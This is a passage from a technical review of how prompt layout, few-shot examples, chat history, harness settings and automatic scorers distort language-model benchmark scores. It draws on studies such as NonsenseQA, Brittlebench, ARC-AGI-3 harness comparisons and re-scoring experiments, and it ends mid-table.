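In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to print the label of the correct answer on questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. They also used exact matching, but first removed surrounding spaces, quotation marks and similar characters. Phi-3 14B scored 72%, compared with 0.00% on MMLU with letters in Lim and Lim's experiment. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and some of the *KCIF* benchmarks have only two options, which raises scores. But easier questions cannot explain a score of zero. Phi-3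 14B can evidently answer with a label, so its zero came from the prompt, the strict scorer or the way Lim and Lim ran the model.

Lim and Lim compressed the models to 4-bit precision to fit them on one graphics card, which may have weakened the models' ability to keep to a format. They did not run full-precision versions for comparison. In the version published in April 2026, they acknowledge that some of the sensitivity may come from how models split text into tokens and generate it. They also tested no proprietary models, which they say may follow instructions better.

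The study therefore gives strong evidence that a trivial change of labels can lower a capable model's score to chance or below, but much weaker evidence that the models fail to understand simple instructions, because it cannot separate format failures from scoring failures. Re-scoring the saved outputs would separate them.

### Nonsense questions and scores that are too high

Changing the format can also produce false evidence of ability. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA from random words. Each of its 1,000 questions has five to twenty words and four answer options of one to six words. The correct option is chosen at random, so no model should beat the chance score of 25%.

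Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, placing five solved examples before each question. They then moved the correct option to the same position in every question and example, repeated this for each of the four positions, and averaged the results. If all five example answers are C, a model can score 100% by answering C again, without any knowledge.

With ordinary letter labels, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4%, Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%, and Ministral-3-8B, the lowest, 40.3%. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% without mentioning them, so reading a model's reasoning would not always reveal the shortcut.

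The paper gives inconsistent scores for the test in which the correct answers were spread over all four positions. The scores are around 25% in the text, as expected if the models were only copying a pattern, but range from 34% to 99% in the detailed results. This discrepancy does not affect the averages over the moved positions.

To remove the shortcut, Nowak and colleagues changed two things. Every option got the same label, a dash, and the model had to repeat the full text of its chosen option instead of giving a letter. A small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity of meaning, then matched the reply to the closest option. Trying the changes separately showed that asking for the full text reduced the scores more than replacing the labels did. With both changes, average scores fell to between 26.8% and 54.0%:

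| Model | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |

Some models stayed well above chance, possibly because the correct option was still in the same place in every list. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol exposes position bias but does not correct it.

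Nowak and colleagues also ran both protocols on five real benchmarks. With dashes and full text, the variance of a model's accuracy across answer positions fell to about a third on average, though it hardly changed on MMLU-Pro. They call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is true for many of the models but not all. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 54.8% to 42.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 82.7% to 72.3% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Part of this drop may come from removing an unfair advantage, since the examples gave away the answer's position on these benchmarks too. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they left the examples unchanged and GPT-OSS-20B still lost nine points, so the new format may have hidden some real ability.

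Matching by similarity also changes how format failures appear in the results, because it credits even an irrelevant reply to the closest option. A model that cannot use the format would tend to score near 25% instead of near zero, and the valid-answer rate would not reveal the problem. Nowak and colleagues did record how often their extraction rules had to fall back on the last sentence of the output. On MMLU-Pro, this happened for 17% of one DeepSeek model's outputs, but for fewer than 4% of each other model's outputs, with one exception.

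NonsenseQA complements the test with blank options, where invalid outputs lower the score below chance. If a new format raises a near-chance score, the evaluator can run nonsense questions in that format. If the model scores above chance on those too, the improvement may come from a pattern in the examples rather than from ability.

### Instructions to give the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave a model the same item under two instructions, a standard one and one that conflicted with the task's usual aim. The conflicting instruction was to select an incorrect option on multiple-choice questions, to name the opposite of the true sentiment for reviews and other short texts, and to return twice the correct answer for arithmetic problems. They used three wordings of each instruction.

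They scored both versions against the original answer key. A model that ignores the conflicting instruction therefore gets a high score in both. Their main measure, the instruction-following failure rate, covers only the items that the model gets right under the standard instruction. If y is the correct answer and ŷˢ and ŷⁿˢ are the model's answers under the standard and conflicting instructions, the rate is

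P(ŷⁿˢ = y | ŷˢ = y)

Conditioning on ŷˢ = y excludes items that the model originally got wrong. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the harness compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the model could not give an invalid answer. This rules out the extraction problem that makes Lim and Lim's results hard to interpret.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5. The table gives results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film review snippets:

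| Model size | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.0% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2B | 80.3% | 92.1% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4B | 91.7% | 36.1% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9B | 94.5% | 20.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27B | 97.5% | 0.5% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

When instructed to choose an incorrect option, the 2B model still chose the correct one on 76.6% of the science questions, so it followed the instruction on only 23.4%. Random guessing would have produced an incorrect option 75% of the time. A score this far below chance is evidence that the model could answer most of the questions correctly.

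The 9B model's results on film reviews show how the same problem can produce a near-chance score. Under the standard instruction, the model was right 90.4% of the time. With the conflicting instruction, it gave the true sentiment 48.7% of the time on average across three wordings, whose scores had a standard deviation of 31 points. If a benchmark asked for and scored the opposite sentiment, the model would get about 51%, and a reader might conclude that it could not judge sentiment at all.

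Larger models generally followed the conflicting instruction more often. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, however, the failure rate rose from 5.2% for the 9B model to 17.7% for the 27B model, even though the larger model solved more problems. The study tested only one model family, with extended reasoning switched off, so it does not show how larger models, or models that reason first, would behave.

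*KCIF* includes larger models and milder instructions. Murthy and colleagues asked models to print the correct answer in capitals, spell it backwards or add one to it if it was a number. Compared with simply printing the label, average performance fell by 36% for GPT-4o, 41% for Llama 3.1 405B and 90% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some of these operations, such as reversing a word, are hard in themselves, so the drop doesn't measure instruction following alone. Murthy and colleagues partly address this by including cases where the instruction should have no effect, such as adding one to an answer that is not a number. Scores in these cases still fell by 5 to 30%.

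### Format sensitivity from 2023 to 2026

The best-known evidence on formatting comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by varying separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of option labels. One layout might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, and another might put them on one line with two vertical bars between them. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches a sample of these layouts for the best and worst scores and reports the difference, called the spread.

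For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues sampled ten layouts and tested models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median spread in scores across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 layouts. Larger models, instruction tuning and more examples did not remove the effect. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single layout was fair to all of them.

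Luck may account for part of the median spread of 7.5 points, but it cannot account for the maximum of 76. The best and worst of ten independent guessers would differ by about five points on 1,000 two-option questions. Luck contributes less than that here, because one model's answers in different layouts overlap.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to scoring. It finds that scores and rankings are considerably more stable across prompts when a language model judges the answers than when fixed rules do, because the rules often mark correct answers wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to the main results of Sclar and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of the permitted answers and so didn't have to extract answers from text. When they matched generated text instead, the spreads were even larger, which suggests that extraction problems add to a sensitivity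 that already exists.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separately measures how much accuracy and parseability vary between formats. Parseability is the share of outputs that the harness can read. If accuracy falls only in formats where parseability also falls, unreadable output is the likely cause. In 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models, format sensitivity differed sharply between models.

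The broadest recent test includes two commercial models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not change the answer. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy from each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
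|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

When Romanou and colleagues added extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt, the two commercial models lost less than two points, while the open models lost five to 22. A loss of two points will not bring a capable model down to chance. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller open ones. This is true for typos, but typos make a question harder to read, while the added spacing and punctuation are closer to a pure change of format. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may differ.

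An average over benchmarks can still hide a format that produces a very low score. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the character that separates the few-shot examples, and GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 78.6% to 33.0%. The mean over 30 characters was 69.3%, so most choices did little harm, but an evaluator who picked the question mark would have seen the 33.0% score, only eight points above guessing.

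## Experiments on few-shot examples and chat history

Changing the separator characters between solved examples had a large effect on GPT-4o's MMLU score. If the evaluator instead presents each example as an earlier exchange in the chat, the chat template can mark the boundaries with tokens the model was trained on. Li and Ni compared the two layouts.

### The same two examples in two layouts

Li and Ni tested 15 open instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, on the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. Each model answered every question under all 16 combinations of four instruction wordings and four option orders, both without examples and with the same two solved examples inline. The harness applied each model's chat template and took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, so no model could give an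 invalid answer.

Llama-3.2-3B averaged 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with them. Li and Ni then gave four of the models the same two examples as earlier chat turns. The table shows accuracy with the options in their original order:

| Model | Examples | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| | Two, inline | 78.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% | 36.6% |
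| | Two, chat turns | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 48.9% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| | Two, inline | 26.8% | 32.2% | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| | Two, chat turns | 74.1% | 71.9% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| | Two, inline | 51.4% | 46.3% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| | Two, chat turns | 73.1% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Falcon3-3B | None | 86.3% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
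| | Two, inline | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| | Two, chat turns | 88.1% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 88.2% |

Under the first wording, Llama-3.2-1B scored 26.8% with inline examples. The lower end of the 95% interval is almost exactly 25%, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The same model answered 74.1% of the same questions correctly when the examples were in chat turns. An evaluator who tried only the inline layout could easily have concluded that a model of this size knows almost no school science.

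We can use the mixture formula to estimate roughly how often the models handled the inline layout properly, assuming that they are as accurate as in the chat layout when they do and score 25% when they don't. By this estimate, Llama-3.2-3B handled about 80% of the inline prompts properly under the first three wordings, but only 18% under the fourth. Llama-3.2-1B handled 4% properly under the first wording.

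The wording also made almost no difference in the chat layout. Without examples, Llama-3.2-1B scored about 20 points lower under the first wording than under the third, but with chat-formatted examples its four scores were within about two points of each other. The examples may show the model what kind of reply to give, which would make it depend less on the instruction. Falcon3-3B stayed within about two points of its original score in both layouts, so inline examples do not harm every small model.

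The loss of accuracy was also much smaller in the larger models. Across all 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples, the gap between the best and worst score was 52 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 45 for Llama-3.2-1B, but less than two for each of the three 7B models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap fell from 26 points at 0.5B to 1.1 at 7B. The 7B models are Qwen and Falcon models, and Li and Ni tested no Llama model above 3B, so their results do not show at what size the Llama models would stop losing accuracy.

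The two smallest models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M, averaged 24.8% and 25.5%, and their scores varied by four and three points across the 32 combinations. If 32 independent guessers took a test of this length, their best and worst scores would differ by about 3.7 points. The results therefore give no sign that one of the prompts worked for these models while the others failed. Li and Ni did not try chat-formatted examples on them, so a format failure remains possible, but the evidence for missing ability is much stronger here than for Llama-3.2-1B.

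### Rankings that reverse

Inline examples also changed the rankings because they hurt some models more than others. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two inline examples. Their order also reversed on three other multiple-choice benchmarks, where Llama-3.2-3B led by four to five points without examples and trailed by 10 to 16 with them.

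Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models over the four benchmarks, with and without examples. With so many comparisons, some apparent reversals would arise by luck, so they used simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all the intervals for a benchmark contain the true gaps about 95% of the time. They counted a reversal only if the intervals for both settings excluded zero, on opposite sides. They found 16 reversals, and Llama-3.2-3B was in 15 of them. In 221 pairs the same model was ahead in both settings, and in the other 33 the evidence was insufficient in at least one setting.

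Averaging the two settings hides the reversals. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B leads Llama-3.2-3B by 6.4 points on average, but this gap is accurate for neither setting and hides the fact that Llama-3.2-3B is better when there are no examples. The pooled comparison gave a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs. In simulated benchmarks where Li and Ni had planted reversals, it gave a false overall winner for 64.6% of the reversed pairs, while the separate comparison never did. The separate comparison is more cautious, and when the simulated ranking was the same in both settings, it identified the winner in 89.5% of pairs, compared with almost 100% for the pooled one.

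Li and Ni therefore report results with and without examples separately, because zero-shot and two-shot accuracy measure different things. Their experiment with chat turns suggests that even "two-shot" is too vague. Averaged over the four wordings in the table, Llama-3.2-3B leads Falcon3-3B by 1.8 points without examples and trails by 20.9 with inline examples. With chat-formatted examples it leads again, by 1.4 points, which indicates that the position of the examples reversed the ranking, rather than their presence.

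### Why inline examples might lower a score

Li and Ni changed only the layout between the two versions. The questions, the instruction, the two examples and the scoring method stayed the same, so neither missing knowledge nor misleading examples can alone explain the difference in scores. The comparison does not show why the inline layout lowered scores, and several mechanisms could produce the same result.

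A model might treat the examples as part of the question. An inline prompt with two examples contains three questions in one user message, and only line breaks and labels mark the last as the one to answer. If the model starts with the first one, its most probable letter will be the answer to that example, whatever the test question is. Separators help set the examples apart, so their effect on GPT-4o's score makes this explanation plausible.

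Copying could also explain the near-chance scores. Several models scored far above chance on Nowak and colleagues' nonsense questions by repeating the answer position used in the examples. On ordinary questions, the same behaviour would pull the score towards 25%. But the chat layout puts the example letters in the assistant's own turns, where models should be at least as likely to copy them, and scores recovered in that layout. Simple copying is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores unless the inline layout somehow encourages it.

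Both mechanisms would show up in the letters a model gives. A model that answers the first example's question would favour the first example's letter, and one that copies the most recent answer would favour the second's. An evaluator could change the two letters independently and see which one the model's answers follow. Accuracy alone is much less informative. Llama-3.2-3B lost 20 to 21 points under each of the four option orders, but this doesn't rule out a fixed letter, because a model locked to one position scores about 25% in every order.

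A third explanation is a mismatch with the chat template. Li and Ni applied each model's template in every condition, so missing markers cannot be the cause. The prompt may still differ from the conversations used in training, where the user's message normally contains a request and the assistant's turn contains the answer. Inline examples put questions and answers together in the user's message. Chat-formatted examples also show that the assistant's turn begins with a bare letter, which is where the harness reads the probabilities. Without that demonstration, the model might be about to write "The answer is", which would make the letter probabilities unreliable. The missing demonstration cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.2-3B scored 88% with no examples.

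A stray space before the answer can also ruin a score. Many models have separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a leading space. The version with the space is the natural continuation after "Answer:" in running text, but the version without it is usually the natural one at the start of an assistant's turn. A harness that uses the wrong versions compares continuations the model would rarely produce. This probably does not explain Li and Ni's result, because the same problem would also have lowered the scores without examples.

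None of these explanations accounts for the fourth wording, which lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 51 points, while the others lowered it by 10 to 12. Li and Ni attribute the drop to an interaction between the examples, the wording and the template, and call it a property of the evaluation harness. They used the same two examples throughout, so other examples might have produced a larger or smaller drop.

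### What changes when the harness applies a chat template

Evaluators who use EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness may change several of these things at once. According to EleutherAI, the option `--apply_chat_template` adds the model's markers, formats the few-shot examples as chat turns, and removes the space that the harness would otherwise insert before the answer. If the score then rises, the evaluator knows that the old prompt was lowering it, but not which part.

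A second option, `--fewshot_as_multiturn false`, keeps the examples inline but leaves the template on. Running the harness with and without it is the closest equivalent to Li and Ni's experiment. Users can also add a system instruction at the start of the conversation, or a fixed opening such as "The answer is: " after the marker for the assistant's turn. With such an opening, the harness reads the probabilities at a point where a letter is a natural continuation.

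The harness supports probability scoring only through interfaces that accept a single string of text. If a company offers only a chat interface, which takes a list of messages, the evaluator has to score generated answers instead. Comparing that model with a locally run model scored by probability would then reflect differences in scoring method as well as differences between the models.

The markers can affect scores even when the prompt contains no examples. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) describes a test of seven open chat models from 2023 and early 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a title in double square brackets. All seven models scored higher with their chat templates. Zephyr-7b-beta was the weakest but gained the most, 39%, with confidence intervals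 of at most about four points either way. The template also added a short system prompt for the models that accept one, so the markers may not account for the whole gain. IFEval tests instruction following itself, so the gains on a knowledge test could be much smaller.

The position of real conversation history matters in much the same way as the position of solved examples. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well models call external software over several turns. They presented the earlier turns, including the model's calls and the software's replies, either as separate messages in the model's chat template or together in one user message. Three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters did about 6 to 8% better with separate messages, although the information was the same. Changing only the random seed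 could shift results on these multi-turn tasks by up to about 3%, so Liu and colleagues averaged three runs.

### Conversations in which earlier turns do harm

A chat layout can also lower performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the pieces arrived in a single message, performance stayed at about 95% of the full-instruction level, so the splitting itself did little harm. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution too early and then stick to it.

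The simulated conversations in that experiment contained the model's own premature attempts, whereas Li and Ni's few-shot turns contained complete questions and correct answers. Chat-formatted examples are therefore safer than an arbitrary conversation of the same length, but they still have to be relevant. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models a conversation about one task and then asked them to do another. Many of the 15 task switches they tried across five datasets significantly reduced performance. An evaluator who runs several benchmarks in one continuous chat could accidentally produce the same effect.

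Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, tested whether earlier turns do harm even when they are on topic and contain nothing the model needs. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of single requests to a chatbot, and placed up to seven related exchanges before each one. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's side of those exchanges, so every model saw the same history. GPT-4.1 then judged whether a model's answer at the end of the conversation was better than the same model's answer to the request alone. If the history made no difference, each answer would win half the time. Graf and colleagues also compared both answers with a single-turn answer from GPT-4:

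| Model | Wins against its own single-turn answer | Wins against GPT-4 after a conversation | Wins against GPT-4 in a single turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% | 26.3% | 27.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | 52.4% | 60.1% |

Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better after a conversation than without one, and seven won at most 42% of the comparisons. The conversations had at most about 4,700 tokens, too few to fill the models' context windows. The loss looks much smaller in the comparison with GPT-4, where most models dropped by less than two points. Only that comparison corrects for answer length, so part of the gap in the first column may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones. Both measures are based on which answer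 a judge prefers, so they do not translate directly into accuracy on questions with an answer key.

How well a model handles earlier turns depends partly on its training. The Olmo 3 models were trained mostly on single exchanges. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of the 7B model on 10,000 artificial conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its MMLU score fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. A different training method raised the win rate by about nine points without that drop. A model trained on few long conversations might therefore benefit less from chat-formatted examples than the Llama models did.

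Sometimes the examples themselves do harm. Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, asked models to predict whether a user would repost a message unchanged, repost it with a comment or write a new post on the subject. The 3,990 cases were divided equally among the three actions, so the chance level was 33.3%. The table gives accuracy with three amounts of information:

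| Model | Message only | With the user's profile | With the profile and past reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 42.2% | 28.8% |
| o1-mini | 33.2% | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.4% | 53.2% | 33.7% |

Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, fell from 53.2% to a near-chance score when the prompt included examples of what the user had done before. GPT-4o-mini fell below chance. A large model that can beat chance without examples can therefore fail to do so when they are added, and an evaluator could discover this only by also running the test without them. Qiu and colleagues did not compare inline examples with chat-formatted ones, so their result does not show that chat turns are harmful.

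Accuracy was lowest for users with a single past reaction, where GPT-4o-mini scored 19.6%, and it rose for users with more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on a few examples. However, the groups contain different users, and the three actions may not be equally common in each group. GPT-4o-mini tended to predict a repost with a comment, and always predicting that action can score well below 33% in a group where few users took it.

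### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

The history a harness keeps has also greatly affected the scores of the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, and a model that makes no progress gets about zero.

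When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every frontier model tested scored below 1%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI looked into the problem after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two features of the standard harness that made it hard for the model to learn during a game. First, the harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once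 the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI wrote a version that kept the hidden reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarizes a history that has grown too long. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found an even larger gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness with an adapter that makes the same two changes, on games that are not public:

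| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points on the standard harness. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed. If the lowest setting switches hidden reasoning off completely, the gain of more than 60 points in the last row must come from compaction or some other difference between the setups, because there was no hidden reasoning to keep. Oddly, the model did worse on the standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that does not reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard harness keeps. In the experiment with tool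 calls, Liu and colleagues found that keeping hidden reasoning between turns improved the results of reasoning models by about 2 to 5%, which suggests that hidden reasoning alone has a smaller effect.

Whether the lower score is a format failure depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and that a sufficiently general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning in view and do so in its products. A human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter score is more relevant to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, while the standard score better reflects how well it manages with only its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled, a practice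 that Li and Ni's reasoning also supports.

The gap remains in the newest results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The harness alone does not explain the scores below 1% in March, which came from other, weaker models. On the standard harness, without the adapter, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. A better setup might have helped the earlier models too, but even if it had tripled Claude Opus 4.6's score, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol's, the score would have been only 1.5%.

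## Re-scoring the same outputs with a different scorer

In most experiments that change a prompt, the change can affect both what the model writes and how well the harness parses it. For example, when OpenAI changed the harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol received different text and played differently. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the scorer. The evaluator saves every output in full, applies a second scoring rule to the saved text and compares the scores. The model does not run again, so any difference must come from the scorers.

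If the score rises sharply and a manual check confirms that the second scorer scores the outputs correctly, a scoring failure caused the low score. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the ability or may have failed to use the format. Re-scoring cannot fix an error that happened before the harness saved the text, such as a numerical overflow recorded as a wrong answer.

### Reasoning marked on its first character

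In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions under five prompts. Four of the prompts led straight to an answer. The fifth was an instruction to think step by step and then give the correct letter on the last line.

The scorer suited only the short answers. It looked at the first character of the reply and, if that was not an option letter, searched for a line containing nothing but a letter. Suppose a model reasons about the planet question from earlier, where C is Mercury:

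```
The order from the Sun is Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars.
Mercury is the closest, so the correct answer is C.
```

The scorer marks the reply wrong because the first character is T and neither line consists of a letter alone. This is a scoring error, since the reply is correct and puts the letter on the last line, as instructed.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then scored the reasoned replies in two other ways. In one, they searched each reply for phrases such as "Final answer: C" or "the correct answer is C". In the other, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and made the model generate one of the four letters.

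| Model | Average of the other four prompts | First character | Text search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Mean | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

Scoring the same replies with the text search raised the mean from 14.2% to 75.5%. According to the paper's text, four of the five models had originally scored below the 25% chance level, but in its table all five did. Even Gemma's 19.8% has a 95% interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%, which is entirely below chance. One would expect scores this low from a scorer that cannot parse most of the replies.

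The first-character scores are above zero partly because the rule can find letters by accident, reading a reply that opens with "Because" as B or one that opens with "Consider" as C. This may explain why the other two methods marked wrong some answers that the first-character rule had marked correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee put these losses at under 3% of the previously correct answers, but their maximum of 14 per model is 2.8% of all 500 questions. The first-character rule had marked only 49 to 99 answers correct for each model, so up to about a quarter of a model's correct marks may have been accidental.

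### Why forcing a letter is a weaker test

Forcing the model to choose a letter gives the highest mean score, but it is weaker evidence of a scoring failure because the model has to run again. The added words change the prompt, and restricting the output to four letters makes an invalid answer impossible. If the original reply stopped halfway through its reasoning, the model can now work out the answer or guess. The letter it chooses may therefore differ from any answer it had already given.

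The difference matters most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the text search and 89.6% with the forced letter, a gap of 93 questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee attribute the gap to replies that kept repeating a letter ("B. B. B.") or hit the 256-token limit. The text search then picked up an early repeated letter instead of the intended answer. Some of these replies may have contained a clear answer that the search missed, and others may never have reached one. Only the first kind is a scoring failure, and the number of each cannot be determined from the totals.

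An evaluator could measure how much the extra step contributes by deleting the reasoning and forcing a letter from the question alone. If the model still scored nearly 90%, the forced-letter score would provide little evidence about the saved replies. However, either method is enough to show that the 14.2% score understates how much school science these models know.

### A suspicious result elsewhere in the audit

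The ARC-Challenge result comes from a larger audit in which Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared ten instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. They measured each model's spread, the gap between its best and worst accuracy over the four prompts without step-by-step reasoning. The correlation between model size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link between size and robustness is still possible.

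The largest spread was 91.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. The model's worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, while guessing would give about 50%. The harness allowed only 32 tokens for these answers, and DeepSeek-R1 models learn to reason at length before answering. The model scored at least 91.6% under at least one prompt, so it evidently answered in time there, but it may have spent its 32 tokens on reasoning under another. Cut-off or unreadable answers are thus a plausible cause of the spread, which Karmakar and Chatterjee treat as sensitivity to prompts. They advise evaluators to keep full outputs so that others can check such cases.

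### How often scorers disagree with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) measured how well automatic scorers recover the answer a person would find in a reply. They ran eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked. Four doctoral students then read 1,000 of the replies, 250 from each of four prompts. Without seeing the answer key, they recorded which letter the model had chosen, or that the reply contained no valid answer.

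The table gives the agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of replies on which two scorers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. In the table, 100 is therefore perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

| Scorer | No format instruction | Reasoning first | Fixed answer format | Solved examples |
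|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
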